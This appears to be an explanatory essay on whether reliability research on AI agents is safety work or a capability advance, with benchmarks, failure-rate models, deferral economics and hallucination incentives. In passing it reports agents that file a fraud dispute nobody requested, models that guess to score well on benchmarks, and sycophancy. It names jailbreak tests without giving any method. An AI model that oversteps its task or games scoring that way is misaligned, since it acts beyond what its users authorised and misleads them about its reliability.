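# Reliability research on AI agents: safety work, capability advance, or both

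## What reliability research is and why its status is disputed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Reliability research aims to make agents perform consistently and predictably, so that they invent fewer facts, state their confidence more accurately and keep to their instructions. Researchers usually class this work as AI safety. Critics of that label reply that unreliability may also be what keeps companies from letting agents work unsupervised, in which case reducing it advances AI just as a more capable model would. The classification matters because some proposed international agreements would restrict research that advances AI capabilities, and their drafters have to decide whether the restrictions should cover reliability work.

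### A refund agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer-service tasks such as refunds, and was built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The agent gets a written policy, access to an order database and a way to call a human. A second language model plays the customer. The agent talks with it, looks up orders, and calls software functions that return an item or cancel a purchase. A trial succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as the policy and the customer's wishes require, and the customer has received the information they asked for. In 2024 the best model succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that frontier models now routinely score above 80% on these older tasks.

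An agent with that score can do refunds. Whether the shop can leave it to do them is another matter. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe an agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Two measures with confusingly similar names put numbers on the problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues estimate both from n trials of a task, c of them successful, and then average over tasks:

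$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If approval was the right answer, the refund agent succeeded in three of its five runs (n = 5, c = 3), which gives a pass@2 of 0.9 and a pass^2 of 0.3. Pass@k suits programming or mathematics, where a checker can discard wrong answers and keep a correct one. Each customer gets only one attempt, so the shop should care about pass^k.

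The gap persists in current models. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to a simulated bank with about 700 internal documents. Sierra measured GPT-5.5 there at 37.4% for a single attempt and 20.6% for succeeding on all four of four attempts. The best single-attempt score has since reached 51.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. GPT-5.5's 20.6% is well above the 2% expected if every task had the same 37.4% chance of success, so the model must succeed dependably on some tasks and rarely on others. A bank could use such a model if it knew which tasks the model does dependably.

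Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, as distinct from its average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on the task scores 1, while one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04.

Agents fail in several ways, each with its own line of research. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay damages. Instruction following is harder to define, because an agent must follow its operator's rules as well as the user's request. In one of the bank tasks, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the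 policy requires the agent to cancel it instead. Agents can also do too much. Sierra found models that did everything required and then filed a fraud dispute nobody had asked for. The best model scores 52.3% on HANDBOOK.md, Surge AI's test of whether agents follow long company policies.

An agent can score well without following its instructions. When Yao and colleagues took the policy document away from GPT-4o, its success rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes evidently came from common sense about shops. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

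Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs, tools or surroundings change, whether by accident or through an attack. A customer may write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", a database may return its fields in a new order, or someone may write a message designed to trick the agent into issuing a payout. Rabanser and colleagues test only accidental changes.

The remaining terms concern cases where the agent is likely to be wrong. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, so an agent whose 90%-confidence decisions are right 55% of the time is badly calibrated. Discrimination is the ability of the confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones. An agent can be well calibrated without this ability. If it is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every decision, its calibration is perfect, but staff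 can't use its scores to choose which decisions to check. In a March 2026 snapshot of Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the top-ranked agent scored 0.93 for calibration and 0.68 for discrimination, where random confidence scores would get 0.5 for discrimination. Discrimination matters for deferral, which means handing a case to a person, or declining to answer, when confidence is low. A shop can also impose deferral by a fixed rule that needs no confidence score, such as no refund above $500 without a supervisor.

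An agent's reliability also depends on its scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, checks and retries. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build complete customer-service agents from a client's records and software, with limits on running costs and on the choice of model. The customer-service agents built by the best coding agent passed 23.9% of simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference version built by human experts. Because the choice of model was restricted, much of that gap presumably comes from the scaffold, which makes reliability partly a matter of ordinary engineering.

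### Compute caps and limits on research

A compute cap bans training AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to end in human extinction if developers build it with present methods. Its proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover models well short of today's best. Inspectors could enforce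 it because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

A cap on computation does not stop capability from increasing, however. Better algorithms and data can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. For a developer at the limit, doubling the efficiency of training helps about as much as doubling the limit would. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that advances toward superintelligence, along with research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Reliability research poses a problem for the drafters of these restrictions because some of it consists of new ways to train models.

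### The argument for restricting reliability work

The argument turns on autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without a person checking or approving each step. It has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Reliability work reduces harm from AI, so it is safety work.
2. Unreliability is a main barrier to autonomous use.
3. Removing the barrier unlocks economically valuable autonomy.
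4. More autonomy adds to the dangers that a restriction on AI research exists to prevent.
5. So the restriction should cover reliability work.

The conclusion does not depend on premise 1, which is a concession to the other side and the reason the conclusion is uncomfortable. The inference also has a gap, because even if premises 2 to 4 hold, the restriction should cover reliability work only if the added danger outweighs the harm the work averts. Someone can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth for that reason alone.

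Incident reports are the natural test of premise 1 because they can show whether a harm came from a mistake, which better reliability might have prevented, or from an agent competently doing something it should not have done. Rabanser and colleagues warn that high reliability scores do not rule out an agent that reliably pursues something its user never wanted, and reliability does not protect against such an agent. Training experiments also bear on premise 1 because they can show whether a method that reduces hallucination leaves a model otherwise unchanged or makes it more capable in general.

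Premise 2 is a claim about why companies hold agents back. Rabanser and colleagues write that people may welcome an agent as an assistant if it gets nine tasks in ten right, yet find it unacceptable as an autonomous system because they can't predict its failures. This is plausible, but surveys and field data are needed to show that companies actually decide this way, and that cost or legal liability would not have held the agent back anyway. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, by the team that ran the reliability study, calls the findings tentative but expresses hope that the modest gains measured can help explain why agents have changed the economy so gradually. That gradual change is consistent with the premise, but also with several other explanations.

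Assessing premise 3 requires field data and a mathematical model of how errors accumulate over a long task and how much effort it takes to check for them. A small gain in reliability might greatly increase the amount of work agents can do unsupervised, or barely change it. Yao and colleagues wrote that solving consistency and rule-following could have "outsized impact on automating several real-world tasks".

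Premise 4 rests mostly on reasoned argument, because there has not yet been a case of anyone losing control of a superintelligence. A company that trusts its agents lets them work with less human involvement and earns money to train its next model. Its agents may also become easier to supervise. Premise 5 also depends on treaty texts, existing laws, and whether anyone can write a rule that covers one kind of reliability work but not another.

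### The self-driving car argument

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) records an early form of the objection. The title refers to presenting gains in general capability, the broad ability that raises a model's scores on most tests at once, as progress in safety. For several fields of safety research, the paper lists common arguments for and against, all under the label "dubious". One argument against work on adversarial robustness, or resistance to attack, is that self-driving cars are not widely used because they are not robust enough, so making them more robust would improve their general capabilities. An opposing argument in the same list is that a person who tolerates poison better is not noticeably more intelligent for it.

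The car argument treats wider use as if it were greater general capability. Suppose a car drives well except when a plastic bag blows across the road. Fixing that fault may be enough for the car to work as a taxi without making it better at anything else. Linking wider use to general capability requires a further claim. The same entry in the list includes one, that robustness implies better internal representations and hence better generalisation, which is "the essence of intelligence". This is a claim about how training works, and experiments can test it.

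Ren and colleagues distrust such verbal arguments on either side and recommend measurement across many models. They found that some robustness tests track general capability closely while others do not. Such measurements can settle the second half of the car argument. They do not refute the first half, because robustness unrelated to general capability could still determine whether the car goes on sale. The five-premise argument depends only on that first half. Ren and colleagues themselves remark that fewer hallucinations would make language models more practical for various applications.

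### Four meanings of "capability advance"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "capability advance" for four different things.

| Meaning | What changes for the refund agent | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ceiling | It settles a kind of dispute that it never settled before | pass@k with many attempts |
| Higher success rate | It more often settles disputes that it could already settle sometimes | pass^1 or pass^k |
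| Lower cost | It does the same work with less computing or money | operations per training run, dollars per task |
| Wider practical use | It pays out without a clerk's approval | share of cases with no human check |

A deployment-enabling gain makes a use practical without raising the difficulty of the hardest task the model can sometimes do. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 refund requests and gets 800 right. It is then given confidence scores that separate its right and wrong decisions fairly well, and it passes its 300 least certain cases to clerks. If those cases include 190 of the 200 errors, the agent decides the other 700 with ten errors, which lowers its error rate from 20% to 1.4%. The model can't do anything new, and it hands over 110 requests that it would have got right, but the shop may now stop checking the cases the agent decides itself.

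Other measures combine these meanings. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. If an agent's success rate on four-hour tasks rises from 40% to 60%, its 50% horizon moves past four hours, even though it could already complete such tasks some of the time. A chart of time horizons then shows a capability advance, where a reliability researcher would see only better reliability.

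Gains in reliability and capability are also linked in practice. Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway by arguing that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching. But they also expect reliability evaluation to be "a basis for accelerating model development", because developers must understand failures to build more capable agents. If they are right, work meant to improve an agent's success rate will sometimes also increase the difficulty of the tasks it can do.

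Treaty drafters have so far written mainly about how capable AI can become and how much computing it needs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft describes limits on training methods that would greatly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or greatly cut the computing needed. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further and includes better frontier training methods that improve the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". A training method that let the shop do without its clerks could count as improving the efficiency of "use".

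## Mathematical models of errors, checking and autonomy

A somewhat more reliable agent could do more on its own, but how much more depends on how errors add up over a long task and how much work it takes to catch them. Simple models of both give surprisingly definite answers, but their assumptions make those answers less certain than they seem.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, the agent completes it with probability $p^n$. For a 100-step task, that probability is about 37% when the agent is right 99% of the time per step, and about 90% when it is right 99.9% of the time.

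Solving for the number of steps gives the longest task H that the agent completes with probability s:

$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \approx \frac{\ln(1/s)}{1-p}$$

The approximation holds when errors are rare. The error rate 1 − p is in the denominator, so cutting it tenfold lengthens the feasible task about tenfold, whatever success rate the user requires. An agent with a 99% success rate per step can take 69 steps before its chance of completing the task falls to 50%, and about 10 before it falls to 90%. At 99.9% per step, the figures are 693 and 105.

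This model blurs the distinction between a higher success rate and a higher ceiling. On a task of 1,000 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts. The first agent could technically already do the task, but someone who tested it a few dozen times would almost certainly not see it succeed, so the improvement would look like a new capability.

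### Small gains per step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks understate progress. For a 50% success rate and p close to 1, a small gain Δp in step accuracy lengthens the feasible task by

$$\Delta H \approx \frac{\ln 2}{(1-p)^2}\,\Delta p$$

so the same gain is worth more the better the agent already is. Going from 90% to 90.5% per step lengthens the task from 6.6 steps to 6.9. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles it, from 69 steps to 138. On a test of single steps both are gains of half a percentage point, and the second looks like the last scrapings of a saturated benchmark.

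Sinha and colleagues then tested real models on a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without intermediate reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

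Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, possibly because of the conversation's length or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models did well after a long, correct history but still did worse after one with errors.

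Two very different remedies worked. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Such training is also one of the main ways developers have made models better at hard problems. For models without it, deleting old turns from the conversation helped. This is a small change to the scaffold, and it suits this task unusually well because updating a running total requires only its latest value. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while rechecking.

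In another test, models had to sum a whole list in a single turn. GPT-5 could sum up to 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could sum up to 432. If errors were independent, those lengths would imply about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per number. These are 2025 models, and addition is a narrow skill. Sinha and colleagues call progress on the task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, and their scoring gives no credit for catching and correcting a mistake. The fivefold gap in length still illustrates their point well, since hardly any ordinary test would detect a difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per number.

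### The half-life model

Real tasks rarely come with a list of steps, which is why time horizons use human time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple description of the horizon data that METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models, had collected: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

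$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where T₅₀ is its 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model converts a horizon at one success rate into a horizon at any other:

$$T_q = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

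An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, about the longest METR has measured for a public model, finishes three days' work half the time. At 80% the multiplier is 0.322, which gives a horizon of 8.7 hours. At 99% it is 0.0145, so a user who will accept one failure in a hundred can trust the agent with only 23 minutes' work.

The evidence for the model was suggestive at best. METR's best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25 where the model predicts 0.32. Given the noise in the data, Ord counted this as agreement. He also calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, as they were then, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. The gap is about six doublings, so it would be shorter if horizons doubled faster.

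If the half-life model were exactly right, reliability research could never close that gap, because the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons would be fixed. The only way to lengthen the 99% horizon would be to lower the failure rate, which would also lengthen the 50% horizon by the same factor. Reliability and capability would then be a single quantity, and a treaty that restricted one would restrict the other.

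### Recovery and falling failure rates

The simple models leave out that agents sometimes recover from errors. If an agent has accuracy p per step, and detects and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do damage, its effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r). With 99% accuracy per step and 90% of errors repaired, the agent behaves like one with 99.9% accuracy. Its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, even though it makes as many initial mistakes per step as before. A coding agent can recover this way by running tests and fixing the errors they expose.

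Ord's model roughly fit the data, which he took as a sign that the agents of early 2025 recovered badly from errors. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on 90-minute tasks and still above 20% on twelve-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would put the twelve-hour figure at 0.4%. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which understates the contrast, apparently because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it. He also pointed out that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

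In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of the METR data that used a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter k:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task proceeds, so most failures come early. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for humans. To convert horizons, one raises the half-life multiplier to the power 1/k. For the agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50%, this gives:

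| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

A falling failure rate improves the odds on long tasks, so this agent would complete a 54-hour task 35% of the time instead of 25%. But it also shortens the tasks that the agent can complete with 99% reliability. Neither model's estimate in the bottom row deserves much confidence, because METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull yet gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concluded that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". Estimates for the longest tasks are also uncertain, since METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its updated set and estimated the rest.

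In a two-parameter model, reliability can in principle improve separately from capability, because k controls the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons. But according to Ord, newer AI models had improved almost entirely through λ, which stretches all horizons in proportion, while k had barely changed.

Even the claim that failure rates fall during a task may be an artefact of averaging over easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Each kind has a constant failure rate. On average, the agent succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks. Its failure rate appears to drop after ten hours because it fails nearly every hard task of that length but still completes most of the easy ones.

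Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull fit with k below 1 is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within each task. Running each task several times can narrow down which of these is happening, but only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as the same work would be as a separate task.

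Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step used the previous result. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added just 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read). A second model showed a larger drop. Neither model was acting as an agent, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about METR's tasks. But if p falls as n grows, $p^n$ is too optimistic, and a failure rate measured on short tasks can't be assumed to hold on long ones.

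### Retries and the cost of checking

An agent that usually fails can still be worth using if a failure only means trying again. *Agent economics: a BOTEC on feasibility*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the half-life model to this case. An agent needs $2^{t/T_{50}}$ attempts on average to complete a task of length $t$, so its cost per success grows exponentially with length, while a person's grows in proportion to it. If the agent costs a hundredth as much as a person per hour of work, it is cheaper for tasks of up to 6.6 half-lives. Making the agent another ten times cheaper adds only 3.3 half-lives to that limit, while doubling the half-life doubles it. On these assumptions, developers gain much more from a lower failure rate than from a lower price.

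The calculation also assumes that telling a success from a failure takes no effort. At 6.6 half-lives the agent fails 99 times in 100. That may be fine if software tests can pick out the one good result, but if a lawyer has to read a hundred contracts to find the sound one, the agent's low price doesn't matter. Reliability is therefore most valuable where checking takes a lot of work.

Checking an agent's work during a task saves more steps than checking only at the end. An agent with 99% accuracy per step takes an average of 273 steps per success if it must redo a whole 100-step task after every failure. It takes 111 if something checks its work after every tenth step and it repeats only the faulty block. Ordinary engineering therefore cuts the steps per success by a factor of about two and a half without changing the model.

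Splitting a task among fresh agents without such checks can lower the chance of success. *On economics of A(S)I agents* points out that if failure rates fall during a task, each fresh agent starts again at the high initial rate. With k = 0.6, a single agent has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task, but 27 agents doing an hour each have only a 7.5% chance of all succeeding. Under a constant failure rate, splitting the task would make no difference.

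### Why language models guess

The check that takes the least effort would be for the agent to flag the work it has probably got wrong. Language models are not naturally good at this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation in two parts, one for each main stage of training.

Pretraining comes first. In this stage a model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that it will produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true. Their proof compares writing with a simpler job, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do that job after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and as an error otherwise. A model that judges badly must also write badly, because it gives too much probability to false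 statements or too little to true ones. The result is a lower bound on the share of false statements it generates:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid?}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err(valid?) is the rate of wrong judgements on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that are plausible enough to consider. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

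Birthdays show how the bound works. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones. Its error rate in judging them is then near one half, and the bound on false statements approaches 100%. For arbitrary facts like these, the share that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of how much the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely misspell a word, because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly.

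None of this makes hallucination inevitable, because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. It would imitate its training text badly, with a large δ, but later training can move a model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't move models far enough because of how developers grade them.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only a little.

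OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanies the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model has higher accuracy, but it would score lower than the newer one if the penalty for a wrong answer were as little as a twentieth of the credit for a right one.

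The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L and abstaining earns 0, then answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version in *Nature*. They used a crude remedy for hallucination that needs no training, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for errors, it raised GPT-5's score on the same answers from 0.05 to 0.28. All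 four models showed the same pattern. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero penalty, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The claim that test scores keep models guessing is less secure than the mathematics of guessing, which is hard to dispute. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names both lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes without separating them empirically. The *Nature* experiment shows which method would score best under each scoring rule, but not that developers would train their models differently if the rules changed. Developers already have a reason to reduce invented facts, because their paying customers dislike them.

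A model can become more useful while answering fewer questions correctly, which matters for classifying reliability work. OpenAI adds that recognizing the limits of one's knowledge can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but if it holds widely, developers could improve a model's ability to judge its limits without making it much more capable.

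### What deferral is worth

The value of that would depend on the cost of errors. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right. A correct task is worth 10, an error costs 200, and a task done by a person nets 2 after wages. If the agent does every task, the company earns 900 and loses 2,000. If people do every task, it makes 200, so the company doesn't use the agent.

If the agent now has confidence scores that flag 20 tasks for a person, and those 20 contain 9 of the 10 errors, the agent does the other 80 and gets 79 right.

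| Who does the work | Agent right | Agent wrong | Done by people | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | −1,100 |
| People do everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Agent hands over 20 at random | 72 | 8 | 20 | −840 |
| Agent hands over the 20 flagged | 79 | 1 | 20 | 630 |

The agent would still get 90 of the 100 right if left alone. The company previously refused to use it but now lets it handle 80% of the work unsupervised, and its profit has more than tripled. Without deferral, the agent's accuracy would have to rise from 90% to 98.2% for the company to earn 630.

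The result follows from the threshold for guessing. An agent with probability c of being right should act alone only if 10c − 200(1 − c) is greater than 2, which means c must exceed 96.2%. An agent that is 90% accurate and can't tell its good work from its bad should therefore never act alone, even if its confidence is well calibrated. With the scores, the agent is 98.75% accurate on the tasks it keeps and would be 55% accurate on those it hands over.

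The result depends heavily on how well the scores separate errors from correct work. Each additional error caught among the 20 flagged tasks adds 210. With seven errors caught instead of nine, the mixed arrangement makes 210, barely more than people alone, and with six it makes nothing. That leaves little room for the scores to become less reliable, which could happen if customers start asking for new things or an attacker learns which requests the agent gets confidently wrong.

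The cost of an error matters just as much. If an error costs less than 70, the company does better letting the agent do everything than relying on people alone, so it can deploy the agent without the scores. If an error costs more than 630, the one error that goes uncaught cancels the advantage over people. Between those figures, a gain in the agent's self-knowledge is enough by itself to make deployment worthwhile. We should not expect it to be enough for a task where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

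The result is less sensitive to other assumptions. The example assumes that people handle flagged tasks as cheaply as any others, though flagged tasks are probably more awkward. Even so, each flagged task would have to lose 19.5 instead of netting 2 before the company went back to using people for everything. The example also assumes that flags cost nothing and arrive before the agent has done anything irreversible. Flagging in time is easy to arrange for a refund but harder for an agent 40 steps into rewriting a database.

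The example also assumes that people make no errors, which affects whether the scores count as a safety improvement. Without the confidence scores, this company would have left all the work to people. Compared with that, the scores add one error per 100 tasks and remove people from 80 of those tasks. Deferral prevents nine errors out of ten only in comparison with an agent that does everything, which the company would never have allowed.

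## Measurements across models: does reliability rise with capability?

In the half-life model, reliability and capability are the same quantity. The deferral example showed that reliability could improve without capability, when an agent gets better at recognizing its limits but can do nothing new. Researchers can check which account fits real models better by measuring both in many models and seeing whether the scores rise together. The answer depends heavily on what they count as reliability.

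### Safety tests that track capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. After putting all the tests on the same scale, the researchers looked for the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. If B is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, then

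$$\text{capability score of model } i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the twelve tests. For each safety test, they then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on that test and their ranking by capability. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models tended to do better on the safety test. The two calibration rows use accuracy on MMLU instead of the capability score.

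| Test | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | stated confidence against outcomes | 95.5% |
| ANLI | questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| AdvGLUE | language questions with typos and rewordings | 65.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | users' votes between two answers | 62.1% |
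| AdvGLUE++ | a stronger version of AdvGLUE | 45.8% |
| RMS calibration error | stated confidence against actual accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | resisting computer-generated attack strings | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| TAP | resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

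Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low and, for comparison, give the average correlation between two capability tests, 67.5%. That figure is a little too low to compare with correlations with the capabilities component, because a composite of twelve tests is less noisy than any one of them and so correlates better with everything. A component that explains 70.8% of the variance must have a correlation of about 84% with a typical test that went into it, since 0.84² is about 0.71. MT-Bench and TruthfulQA come close to 84%, so for these models they measured general capability nearly as well as the capability tests themselves did. Chatbot Arena and AdvGLUE are well below 84%.

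The high figures are weaker evidence about reliability research than they seem. MT-Bench is the closest of these tests to instruction following, but a language model grades the answers to its 80 conversational questions, and a grader naturally scores cleverer answers higher. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version requires the model to pick an answer, so like most benchmarks it gives no credit for answering "I don't know."

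Whether robustness rises with capability seems to depend on the kind of robustness tested. AdvGLUE disturbs ordinary language questions, but the undisturbed questions already had a correlation of 61.7% with capability, and the disturbances didn't much change what the test measured. The split was clearer in image models. Performance on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, while performance against deliberate attacks that slightly alter an image's pixels had a correlation of −41.8%. For the self-driving car argument, this suggests that a car that copes better with strange but natural scenes is probably a better driver in general, but one that resists a doctored road sign may not be.

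### Why two measures of calibration disagree

The strangest result is that two standard measures of calibration correlate very differently with accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% for one and 20.1% for the other. The correlations for image models were similar, at 98.5% and 15.2%.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RMS (root mean square) calibration error compares confidence with a(c), the share of answers given at that confidence that were right. Lower is better for both. The two are related by

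$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(c-y)^2\right]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(a(c)-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\right]}_{\text{refinement term}}$$

The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term is small when the answers at each level of confidence are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Three imaginary models show what this does to the score:

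| Model | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right 60% of the time, always 60% confident | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| B: right 90% of the time, always 99% confident | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| C: right 60% of the time, 90% confident on three-fifths of questions and 15% on the rest, accurately in both cases | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Model B is overconfident, but it has a much better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated model A because it is right more often. When models differ widely in accuracy, the score's refinement term outweighs its calibration term, so the score measures little more than accuracy. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS calibration error instead.

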